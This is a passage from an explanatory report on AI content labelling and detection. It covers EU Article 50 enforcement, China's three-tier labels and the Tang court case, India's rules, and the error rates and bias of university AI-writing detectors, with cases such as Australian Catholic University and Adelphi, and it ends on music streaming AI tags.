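She contrasts this with public debate, which focuses on labels. About 98% of the statements came from the platforms' own initiative. Very few came from notices by users or by trusted flaggers, which are organisations with official standing to report illegal content. This raises doubts about how much users can achieve with tools for reporting suspected AI content.

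The figures are not counts of posts, and they do not show that a platform objected to the use of AI. Sekwenz adds that they reflect how each platform reports, and that they cannot be used to measure how often platforms label content without filing a statement.

Meta counted "AI info" labels on more than 330 million pieces of Instagram content in October 2024 alone. Even if most of them were outside the EU, the 1.42 million labels reported across all platforms in two and a half years cannot be close to the real total. The ratio of 91 to one therefore describes what platforms report and is a poor guide to how often they label content.

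Almost 98% of the statements also come from one company, Meta. Facebook filed about 118.3 million and Instagram 31.4 million, while X filed 2.7 million. If Meta changed how it classifies removals, the figures would seem to show a change across the whole industry.

The data do support a concern about mistakes, because a person whose work is wrongly placed in this category may lose much more than a caption with no AI label. Sekwenz argues that people need to know why a platform classified their work as synthetic, which parts it objected to and what happened as a result, and need a way to contest the decision.

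The code offers limited help to people whose handmade work is labelled as AI-generated. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage signatories to let people report missing or incorrect labels, and signatories must review reports that come with evidence. But the signatories' duty to fix problems covers breaches of Article 50, which are mainly missing or unclear notices. A false AI label on a painter's handmade picture is a different problem, and the platform that added it may not be a deployer.

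### Enforcement since August 2026

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two.

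As of the first week of December, it is too early to judge how strictly the authorities will apply these rules. Deployers have had to label since 2 August, but providers had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Deepfakes from before August need no label, although the European Commission encourages people who still distribute them to add one.

On 18 November the European Commission listed 266 organisations that had signed the code, 103 of them for the section on marking and 219 for the section on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the marking section. Signatories of the labelling section included Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. Adobe and TikTok were on neither list, but signing is optional and a company can comply without it.

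The code may still matter to companies that do not sign it. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may treat compliance as a reason to reduce a fine. The European Commission expects other companies to show how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

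## China's labels for confirmed, possible and suspected AI content

Since 1 September 2025, Chinese platforms have had three notices to choose from: AI-generated, possibly AI-generated, and suspected by the platform to be AI-generated. These notices show how strong the evidence of AI involvement is, whereas the EU's icons can show whether AI generated a work or modified it.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules in March 2025 with three other government bodies. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a translation titled *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). A mandatory national standard, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), gives the technical details.

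### Duties of generators, platforms and users

The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes generated or synthesised with AI. A company that offers a generator must attach a visible label if its service could confuse the public. The standard's examples include chatbots, cloned voices, face swaps, image generators and any other service that generates or significantly changes content. Neither document has a list of exempt edits like the European Commission's.

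The visible label must mention AI and either generation or synthesis. On a picture, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. On a video, the label must appear at the start and stay for at least two seconds. A text can carry a small "AI" in the corner instead of a full phrase, and a recording can carry the Morse code for "AI" (short, long, short, short).

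The company must also put an embedded label in the file's metadata. This contains a code for whether the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a number unique to that piece of content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. Yu Yonghe, the head of the regulator's technology bureau, explained in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that watermarks are more robust, but many small and medium-sized sites lack the skills to handle them.

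People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must give them a way to do so. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the company that runs the AI generator may supply one, provided its service agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The company must then keep a log for at least six months.

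### How a platform chooses a notice

Under Article 6 of the Measures, a platform first checks the file's metadata for an embedded label. If the metadata make clear that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so. If there is no embedded label but the user has declared the content AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it may be. If there is neither an embedded label nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, it tells viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

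| Evidence | Notice to viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An embedded label identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No embedded label, but the user declares AI content | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither of these, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces | The platform suspects that it is AI-generated | 3 |
| None of these | No notice | None |

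In the first three cases, the platform also adds its name or code and the number it assigns to the content to the metadata. Yu says platforms have no duty to detect AI content, because many could not do it well. But a platform that finds traces of AI generation and considers the content suspect must add the notice.

The order of the checks produces some odd results. If the nurse from Porto posted her translated article on a Chinese platform and declared the translation, the platform would label it as possibly AI-generated, although she knows exactly what the model did. A picture with "AI-generated" printed in the corner would be labeled only as suspected if somebody had stripped its metadata and the user had declared nothing. The three notices therefore rank types of evidence, and a lower notice does not always mean that the content is less likely to be AI-generated.

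### A human-made video that the platform suspects

Suppose a woodcarver films herself making a duck, edits the clips on her phone and posts the video. She used no generative AI, so she declares nothing and the file has no embedded label. The platform's detector classifies her hand movements as unusually smooth and flags the video.

The platform has to put a notice beside the video saying that it suspects AI. It also writes code 3 into the file. If a fan downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may read the code. The Measures do not clearly settle what that platform should do, because its first check is for metadata showing that the content is AI-generated, and code 3 shows only that another company suspected it was. Copies of the video could still carry the code after the first platform had withdrawn its notice.

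The Measures give the woodcarver no appeal procedure. She can use the platform's own complaints system, if it has one, and then sue. The best guide to her chances in court is the case of Tang, who posted about two hundred characters of advice to students on holiday jobs and driving lessons. The platform classified the post as unlabelled AI content, hid it and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* translates the Beijing Internet Court's account of the case.

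The court accepted that the platform's contract with users allowed it to check for AI content. It also held that users should normally provide some initial evidence of human work, such as drafts, originals or source files. Tang had written the post on the spot and had none, so the court thought it unreasonable to ask for any. Because the platform controlled both the algorithm and the decision, it had to justify or at least explain its finding.

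The platform failed to do either. It submitted the algorithm's official registration, but the court could not tell whether the registration had anything to do with the dispute. Its human reviewers had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion, a test the court found unscientific and unpersuasive. The test was poorly suited to advice about driving lessons, which people can write well without any emotion. The court ordered the platform to restore the post and delete the violation from its records. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

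The woodcarver would probably have to produce more evidence than Tang did, because people who edit video usually have the original clips. If she showed them to the court, the platform would have to explain why it still suspected her. If she had deleted them to free space on her phone, the outcome is harder to predict. Tang's exception applied to writing that never had a draft, and a judge might decide that a filmmaker could have kept her footage.

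The woodcarver's case also differs from Tang's because she has only received a notice, whereas Tang was challenging a punishment. The platform could argue that its statement is true, since it does suspect her. A court might accept that, or might also require reasonable grounds for suspicion. The ruling does not settle the question, and Beijing Internet Court decisions do not bind other courts.

The judges have since put more of the burden on platforms. The Beijing Internet Court's *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026) advises platforms to explain to users, in terms they can understand, how their algorithms work and how to correct a mistake, and rejects trade secrecy as a sufficient reason for refusing. Fei (2026), in *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*, reports a broader statement by Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, that platforms should have to prove that a penalty is lawful and reasonable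 because they write the rules, impose the penalties and hold the records.

### Is it better to publish a suspicion?

With only two classes, a platform that is unsure about a video must either call it AI-generated or say nothing. China's third notice lets the platform describe what it knows more accurately. A viewer can then treat the woodcarver's video with some caution without concluding that she is a fraud. Researchers could also use the codes to count doubtful cases separately from confirmed ones.

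But the notice appears beside her work, and she has no equivalent way to respond. The Measures let her declare that she used AI, which would change "suspected" to "may be", but give her no way to declare that she didn't. Customers who see "suspected" may reasonably assume that the platform has good evidence. The word is also more accusatory than "possible", in Chinese as in English, even though the "possible" notice is the one given to people who have admitted using AI.

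The evidence behind the suspicion may be weak. The computer scientist Liu Xiaoming puts the accuracy of current text detectors at about 80% to 90%, according to Zhou and Ma (2026, *AIGC检测结论和研究者真实的智力劳动发生冲突*). The Measures set no minimum score for labeling content as suspected, so one platform could show viewers the same warning at 55% confidence that another shows only at 95%.

Platforms also have a reason to set the score low. Yu promised inspections and strict treatment of sites that repeatedly refuse to correct problems, whereas a false suspicion usually leads only to a complaint. The Tang ruling makes false suspicions slightly riskier for platforms, but few people will go to court over a notice on a video.

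The notice would be fairer if the platform gave its reason, for example that it had found another generator's logo in the corner of the picture. The current category groups that strong evidence with uncertain detector results. Removing the notice while a user's complaint is pending would also help, at least when a detector score is the only evidence and the content poses no urgent danger.

### What the labels have achieved so far

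In its March 2025 announcement, reproduced on zgm.cn, the regulator said labels were meant to alert the public and help officials supervise and trace content. Yu's figures, from about four months after the rules took effect, suggest that the large companies adopted labelling quickly. Generators including Doubao and DeepSeek had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms including Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had added notices to more than 220 million. The two totals are not comparable, because most of what people generate with a chatbot never appears on a social network.

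In a survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. The survey was run by the secretariat of the committee that issued the scheme's technical guidance, which had an interest in a favourable result. Yu's totals show that companies are labelling on a huge scale, but they don't separate the three notices or count mistakes, so they don't show how many people are in the woodcarver's position.

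The number of lawsuits over platform penalties does not show how often people dispute AI labels. Fei reports that the Beijing Internet Court accepted 311 such cases in 2024, 2,970 in 2025 and 6,909 in the first ten months of 2026. These include disputes over frozen payments to shops and bans for misleading livestreams, and the court has not said how many concern AI labels.

Correct labels can also fail to protect viewers. Zhang (2026), in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, an October comment for the newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a series of AI-generated boys called Xiaohai who wept on short-video sites about their poverty. Older viewers bought goods to help them, and some took trains to visit them. The accounts had labelled the videos as AI-generated, as the Measures require. Zhang complains that the lettering was small, that some viewers did not understand it, and that the label had become a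 pass for fraud. These viewers needed somebody to stop the sellers, and a more certain label would not have helped them because the videos already carried the most certain one.

### Tracing and control of speech

Yu describes the scheme as a way to establish what content is AI-generated, "who generated it," and where. He connects it with fraud, forged evidence, social stability and national security. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, says the aim is to eliminate false and harmful information as far as possible without affecting the user's experience. A labelling system with that aim can also support censorship in a country where the government has wide power to decide what is harmful.

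The embedded label identifies the company and gives the piece of content a number. It does not contain the user's name, but the company may be able to match the number to an account. Chinese platforms already verify many users' identities, so officials can often find the person who posted something without the label. The label also lets them trace content to the service that generated it, which matters when one person makes a video and another posts it. The Measures themselves do not limit who may consult the records or for what kind of offence.

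There are good reasons to want such a route. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a fake video of people fleeing as a glass-bottomed bridge collapsed in Hunan. The police say the video caused public panic. But officials could also use the same number to find someone who generated a cartoon mocking a mayor. C2PA, by contrast, lets makers choose whether to identify themselves.

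Tracing is limited because, to save platforms money, the embedded label records only the latest platform to carry the content. A screenshot can also remove the metadata, as it can with Meta's labels.

Labels are part of a larger system of control. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts by September. The campaign covered false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to children. The figures therefore show how readily the authorities remove AI content they object to, labelled or not, rather than how often the labelling rules are broken.

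A platform under political pressure could discredit genuine protest footage by marking it as suspected AI, avoiding the controversy of deleting it. Tang's case was not political and does not show that platforms do this. But the Measures do not require platforms to publish evidence for the notice, so viewers would struggle to tell such a case from an honest mistake.

Private individuals who call something fake have less protection than platforms. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) includes the case of a man in Yangzhou who, according to the police, falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. He had also invented an accident involving a self-driving vehicle. Most of the people in the published cases received administrative penalties. By contrast, Tang's platform, which wrongly penalised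 a post as AI-generated, only had to restore the post and clear the record.

### India's rules on synthetic content

In October 2025, India's information technology ministry proposed a much larger label than China's. It would cover at least 10% of the display on synthetic visual content, and a recording would carry its notice during the first 10% of its length. On a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, this would mean a band 150 pixels deep across the whole width. The Chinese standard would require lettering 50 pixels high in a corner or along an edge.

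The final text, the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026, took effect on 20 February 2026 without the 10% minimum. It kept the duty to label prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed metadata or a similar permanent record, including a unique identifier. Requiring a prominent label is vaguer than requiring one of a fixed size, but the label no longer has to cover a tenth of every picture.

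The Indian rules apply to audio and visual depictions of people or events that viewers are likely to take for real. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the meaning. This resembles the EU's test for standard editing.

Large platforms in India must ask users to declare synthetic content and use technical measures to check their answers. If the declaration or the check confirms that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it. India has no official label for content that is only suspected of being synthetic. The woodcarver's video would therefore carry either no label or one calling it synthetic, depending on how much evidence the platform considered enough.

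## AI detectors and student writing

China's rules set no minimum score for labelling a post as suspected AI, so each platform has to choose one. A university that uses an AI detector faces the same choice, and a mistake can delay a student's degree. The university has few other signals, since metadata and watermarks are unreliable for plain text and a student who breaks a ban on AI is unlikely to admit using it.

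### How a detector scores an essay

Many detectors use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word, or piece of a word, a probability based on the words before it. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the text's entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. If the model gave every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in fifty it would be 50.

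Language models favour probable words, so their writing is usually predictable, or low in perplexity. But people write predictable sentences too, especially when they have a small vocabulary or follow a set format. Some detectors therefore also measure burstiness, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as how much the surprise varies across a text. A person may follow a forty-word sentence with a four-word one, while a model's sentences tend to be more even in length.

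Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) explains that people can choose the features a classifier uses, such as perplexity, or let it learn its own from the raw text. Learned features usually give slightly better results, but they are hard to inspect and may work badly on new kinds of essay.

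A classifier that Al Ali and colleagues trained on Czech text recognised 71.6% of essays by native schoolchildren as human. When they replaced the non-breaking spaces in those essays with ordinary spaces, which look the same, the figure fell to 42.4%. The classifier had apparently learned to associate rare characters with human writing.

A plagiarism checker can show a teacher the passage that a student copied, but an AI detector usually has no original to show because the model generated new text. The teacher gets a score and perhaps some highlighted sentences, and the student has nothing specific to rebut.

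### Choosing the cut-off

A detector's score leads to an accusation only if it exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, treat this threshold as a policy choice that depends on whether it is worse to flag human writing or to miss AI writing.

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports results for a detector called EditLens and counts scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and higher scores as AI-generated. Essays that score 0.62 and 0.64 are barely different, but under these cutoffs a university that allowed AI editing and banned AI generation would clear one student and investigate the other.

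The costs of the two errors give a rule for choosing the cut-off. Let p be the probability that AI wrote an essay, given everything the teacher knows. C_FP is the cost of accusing an honest student, and C_FN is the cost of missing an AI-written essay. Flagging the essay has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the student is honest with probability 1 − p. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

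p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case, the cut-off probability for flagging a text as AI-generated is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. How bad a false positive is depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads only to a friendly conversation, a false positive might be half as bad as a miss, and the cut-off would fall to about 0.33.

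Any cut-off short of certainty weighs one student's wrongful punishment against other students' cheating, even if nobody states the ratio, though some people will object that a university should never make that comparison. A university that acts only when the probability of cheating is at least 0.99 is treating a false accusation as 99 times worse than a miss.

A detector's score is not the p in this rule. Jabarian and Imas point out that the same score means different things in different detectors. They suggest that a university set a "policy cap", such as a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and adjust each detector to meet it. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram, a commercial product, met that cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI writing. A cap makes detectors easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how many false accusations are acceptable.

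### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science made a similar argument long before AI detectors existed. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. Scientists must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

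Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could avoid these value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others. A detector company could likewise say that it supplies a score and the university decides what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 must first accept that 0.8 is the right figure, which is also a decision under uncertainty.

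Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to earlier stages of research. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed cancer. Calling the doubtful slides malignant could lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign could leave people unprotected. Detector companies make comparable decisions before their software scores any student's essay, such as whether to label a human draft polished by a model as human or AI in the training data.

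Douglas also argues that values may help people decide how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence themselves. A teacher who hates cheating may reasonably want a lower cut-off, but that hatred does not make a particular student more likely to have cheated.

### A thousand essays

Suppose a university uses a detector to check 1,000 essays. AI wrote 100 of them, and the detector catches 80 of those. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 90% of its 89 flags are correct. If the rate is 4%, it flags 36 human essays, and only about 69% of its 116 flags are correct.

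If each missed AI essay counts as 1 unit of harm and each false accusation as 9, a university with no detector has a total of 100, because it misses all 100 AI essays. If it punishes everyone whom the 1% detector flags, the misses add 20 and the false accusations add 81, for a total of 101. At 4%, the total is 344. Given those values, a detector with a 1% false positive rate is no better than none if a flag alone is enough to convict. At 0.1%, the total would fall to about 28.

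The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students submit AI-written essays. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others, so nearly four in ten flags would be mistaken.

The share of human work that a detector flags is different from the share of its flags that are wrong, but the two are easily confused. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, claims a false positive rate below 1% for documents in which it finds at least 20% AI writing. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection* gives a rate of around 4% for single sentences, but explains it as the likelihood that a highlighted sentence is a mistake, which is the share of flags that are wrong. In the example above, a 4% false positive rate meant that 31% of the flags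 were wrong.

Students also submit many essays. If each essay written without AI had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, a student who wrote 40 would have about a one in three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. In practice, mistakes probably cluster among people with particular writing styles, so some students would face repeated accusations and others none.

Clustering of false positives matters most when they fall on a recognisable group. Suppose that 90 of the 900 human authors write in a second language and have a false positive rate of 10%, while the other 810 have a rate of 1%. The detector wrongly flags 9 second-language writers and about 8 others. Second-language writers are a tenth of the human authors but receive about half the false flags. The overall false positive rate is still only 1.9%, which a vendor could advertise as low.

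If both groups use AI equally often, a flag also means something different for each:

| | Second-language writers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Human essays | 90 | 810 |
| Human essays flagged | 9 | 8 |
| AI essays | 10 | 90 |
| AI essays flagged | 8 | 72 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 90% |

A teacher who treats every flag as equally strong evidence would be wrong about second-language writers more than half the time. The university could raise the cut-off for that group, but it would first have to classify students by language, and it would then miss more of the group's AI use. Discovering the disparity also requires recording who belongs to which group, as with racial statistics.

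### The 2023 study of second-language writers

The best-known early finding is much worse than the 10% rate in that example. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

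Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors were more likely to flag writing with a limited vocabulary. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average false positive rate fell to 12%, so the detectors were less likely to label the essays AI-generated after AI had edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose to 57%.

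The samples were small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language. The rewriting experiment partly addresses the differences between the groups, because it changed each essay's wording but kept its subject. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and Liang and colleagues warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently.

### What newer tests found

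Al Ali and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same two sets of essays. It flagged none of the American essays and 23.1% of the TOEFL ones. The TOEFL rate is far below the 2023 average, but the gap between the two sets is still large. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to entropy, so low perplexity no longer seems to explain the difference. In Czech, the researchers found no systematic bias against second-language writers. Essays by second-language writers had higher entropy than those by native schoolchildren, probably because grammatical mistakes are hard to predict.

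The best evidence on real applicants is more encouraging. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They measured false positives on essays from 2020 to 2022, because ChatGPT came out only the day before the 2022 deadline. The commercial detector GPTZero, at its strictest setting, flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

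These low rates depended on how the researchers treated texts that either detector classified as "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed verdicts as AI use, Pangram's false positive rate for 2022 applicants rose from 0.5% to 11.9%. Applicants to a competitive graduate programme may also write better English than the people who wrote the TOEFL essays.

Other tests have also found that commercial detectors now rarely mistake purely human text for AI writing. Epoch AI tested versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. In Jabarian and Imas's tests on 1,992 human passages, Pangram flagged none at a cut-off of 0.5 and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. Neither collection contained student essays, but HEPI's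 *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study of 160 genuine student assignments that all scored zero.

Free detectors from research projects vary much more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags every manuscript has its cut-off in the wrong place for this kind of writing. Professional human editing reduced one detector's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, though that seems unlikely to have produced such contradictory results.

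Liang and colleagues' 61% figure therefore no longer describes the best detectors. A university still cannot use Pangram's error rate to defend a different product, and it needs test results for its own students at the cut-off it uses.

Universities can also learn little about partly assisted writing from low false positive rates. Hao reports that no generally applicable method can reliably identify essays that mix human and AI work. Second-language students who use a model to translate or correct their own sentences, as the nurse in Porto did, are likely to produce such essays. Jabarian and Imas recommend a conservative cap in education partly so that detectors are unlikely to flag work for help with grammar.

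Students can often avoid detection if they try. Epoch AI gave models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors missed 10% to 18% of these pieces, but caught nearly everything the models wrote from a basic prompt. Jabarian and Imas ran AI text through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI writing, and found that GPTZero then missed around half or more of most kinds of text. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

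### Six months at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating*. Many of the allegations may have been justified. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation, according to Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025).

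One of the students ACU cleared was Madeleine, a 22-year-old in the last year of a nursing degree. According to RNZ (2025), she was on a hospital placement and applying for graduate jobs when the university emailed her about an "Academic Integrity Concern" and asked her to explain in writing why this might have happened. The investigation took six months, during which her transcript showed "results withheld". She believes the damage had already been done when the university cleared her.

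NDTV reports that students had to prove their innocence, while the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report. Turnitin had warned that its detector should not be the only basis for action against a student. This burden of proof makes Broadley's figure hard to interpret. Some students whose cases ACU dismissed may have used AI, and some it found guilty may have had no way to show that they had not.

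In March 2025, seven months before the story became public, the university told staff that it would pilot switching off Turnitin's AI indicator from 17 March (ACU, 2025). After that date, staff could no longer see the indicator's percentages.

A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, that a hearing over an AI detector's result lasted about five minutes, and that the only question was whether the student could think of a reason for the result. According to UMSU, the student then heard an admission that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. Few students could answer that question. Even Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, says he cannot explain in detail why his own detector flags a text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*.

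### Newby's case against Adelphi University

Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that the university considered "too advanced" for a student at his level. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. After a misconduct hearing, Adelphi recorded a violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. According to Newsday, Newby said that he had written the essay himself and that his learning and neurological disabilities, and the tutoring he received for them, had influenced his style.

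Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging an institution's decisions. He said in the lawsuit that Adelphi had not allowed him to appeal, but the law firm Steptoe describes an unsuccessful internal appeal in *AI and plagiarism in higher education*. On 28 January 2026, Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that Adelphi's finding and its denial of his appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She ordered the university to expunge his record, according to Newsday.

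An Article 78 judge asks whether a decision was reasonable, so the ruling does not establish who wrote the essay. Newby had to persuade the court that Adelphi had no rational basis for its finding, which is harder than raising a doubt at a fair hearing. By contrast, the court in the Beijing case about Tang's post on holiday jobs expected the platform to explain its finding.

Newby is autistic, and other autistic writers have complained of similar accusations. Chambers and Kelley examined about 60,000 Reddit posts for a bias against autistic writers in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (2026). A 2019 OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic. The result cannot show how Turnitin treated Newby's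 essay.

### What undetected use costs honest students

The harms discussed so far come mostly from false accusations. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) adds the emotional strain of a formal investigation. University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* lists withheld grades, failed subjects and damaged graduation prospects. Undetected AI use can also harm people. If a course awards a fixed number of top marks, a student who submits a model's essay can take one from somebody who did the work. A nursing student who lets a model answer every assignment on drug doses may qualify without knowing the doses.

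The programme in the admissions study banned generative AI, and applicants signed a statement that they had not used it. GPTZero still classified at least one essay from 56% of the 2025 applicants as AI-written. Isley and colleagues also found that essays improved after ChatGPT was released, especially in grammar, style and clarity, so applicants who obeyed the ban were competing against more polished work.

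In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's estimated chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants, or by 2.6 points after the researchers also adjusted for essay quality. The programme had not used a detector, so the researchers tested whether admissions officers could recognise AI writing themselves. Five officers each assessed up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

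The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero classified them as AI-written. An honest applicant with a suspicious style could therefore lose marks without being accused. Abandoning detectors would not remove these false positives. A good detector could reduce them by clearing people whom a reader wrongly suspects, provided the university allowed for the fact that detectors also miss some AI writing.

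The formula for choosing a detector's cut-off should include the harms of both false accusations and undetected cheating, but these are difficult to compare. A false accusation seriously harms one student, who can describe it to a journalist. Undetected cheating may harm each honest classmate only a little, and most of them will never know. A university will probably set its cut-off too high if it counts only the complaints it receives, and will set it too low if it counts only cheating. The streaming services that scan music for AI and the newsletter platform Substack have to weigh similar harms when they use detectors.

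### Drafts and keystrokes

Evidence of how a student wrote an essay can settle cases that a detector's score cannot. The Markup's *AI detection tools falsely accuse international students of cheating* (2023) describes an instructor, Hahn, who met a student on Zoom after Turnitin flagged the student's paper. Hahn explained the flag and asked to see notes. The student, who did not know in advance that the meeting was about AI, immediately showed him drafts and PDFs with highlighted passages, and Hahn concluded that the detector was wrong. Turnitin also flagged most of another paper, though Hahn had worked with that student on its outline and drafts.

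Software can record the writing process in more detail. Hao explains that people usually type in irregular bursts, with pauses, backtracking and revisions. A pasted essay lacks these traces, and a student who retypes a model's text produces a different pattern from one who is composing. These records work best in supervised tests, where the software can capture every keystroke.

For fixed essay questions, Hao and a colleague built a detector that compares a student's essay with a pool of perhaps 200 AI-generated essays on the same question. A match gives the student a passage to examine and dispute, as a plagiarism report does. The method fails when students choose their own subjects, because nobody can prepare a large enough pool in advance.

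Process evidence also has gaps. A student can ask a model for rough drafts as well as a final one, and a keystroke log cannot show that an idea came from a chatbot in another window. Some honest students write a short essay in one sitting or delete their old versions. If the university asks for drafts only after a flag, these students, like Tang, have none to show. Asking everyone to keep a version history from the start of the course would be fairer, but it would mean monitoring how every student works to catch the ones who cheat.

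## AI tags on music streaming services

Streaming services receive too many songs to question every musician, so they have to rely on software or on what the supplier of a song declares. Deezer, a French streaming company, uses software to identify fully AI-generated recordings, tags them and keeps them out of its recommendations. Spotify displays the AI use that rights holders choose to declare, with separate credits for parts of a song such as the vocals and the instruments.

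### What a detector can find

Deezer has run its detector since the beginning of 2025 and has shown listeners an AI label since June of that year. It applied for two patents in December 2024. According to Deezer (2025), they cover different methods of finding signatures unique to synthetic content.

SubmitHub, which sells promotion to musicians, has its own detector that combines the findings of two models to predict whether a song is human, hybrid or AI. According to SubmitHub's *AI Song Checker*, one model turns the audio into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and looks for patterns in the texture.

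A detector of this kind looks for traces of how a machine produced the sound, so Deezer's category describes the recording and does not show who wrote the song. The detector flags a recording in which a model sings a poet's lyrics and plays all the instruments, but not one in which a band performs a song written by a chatbot.

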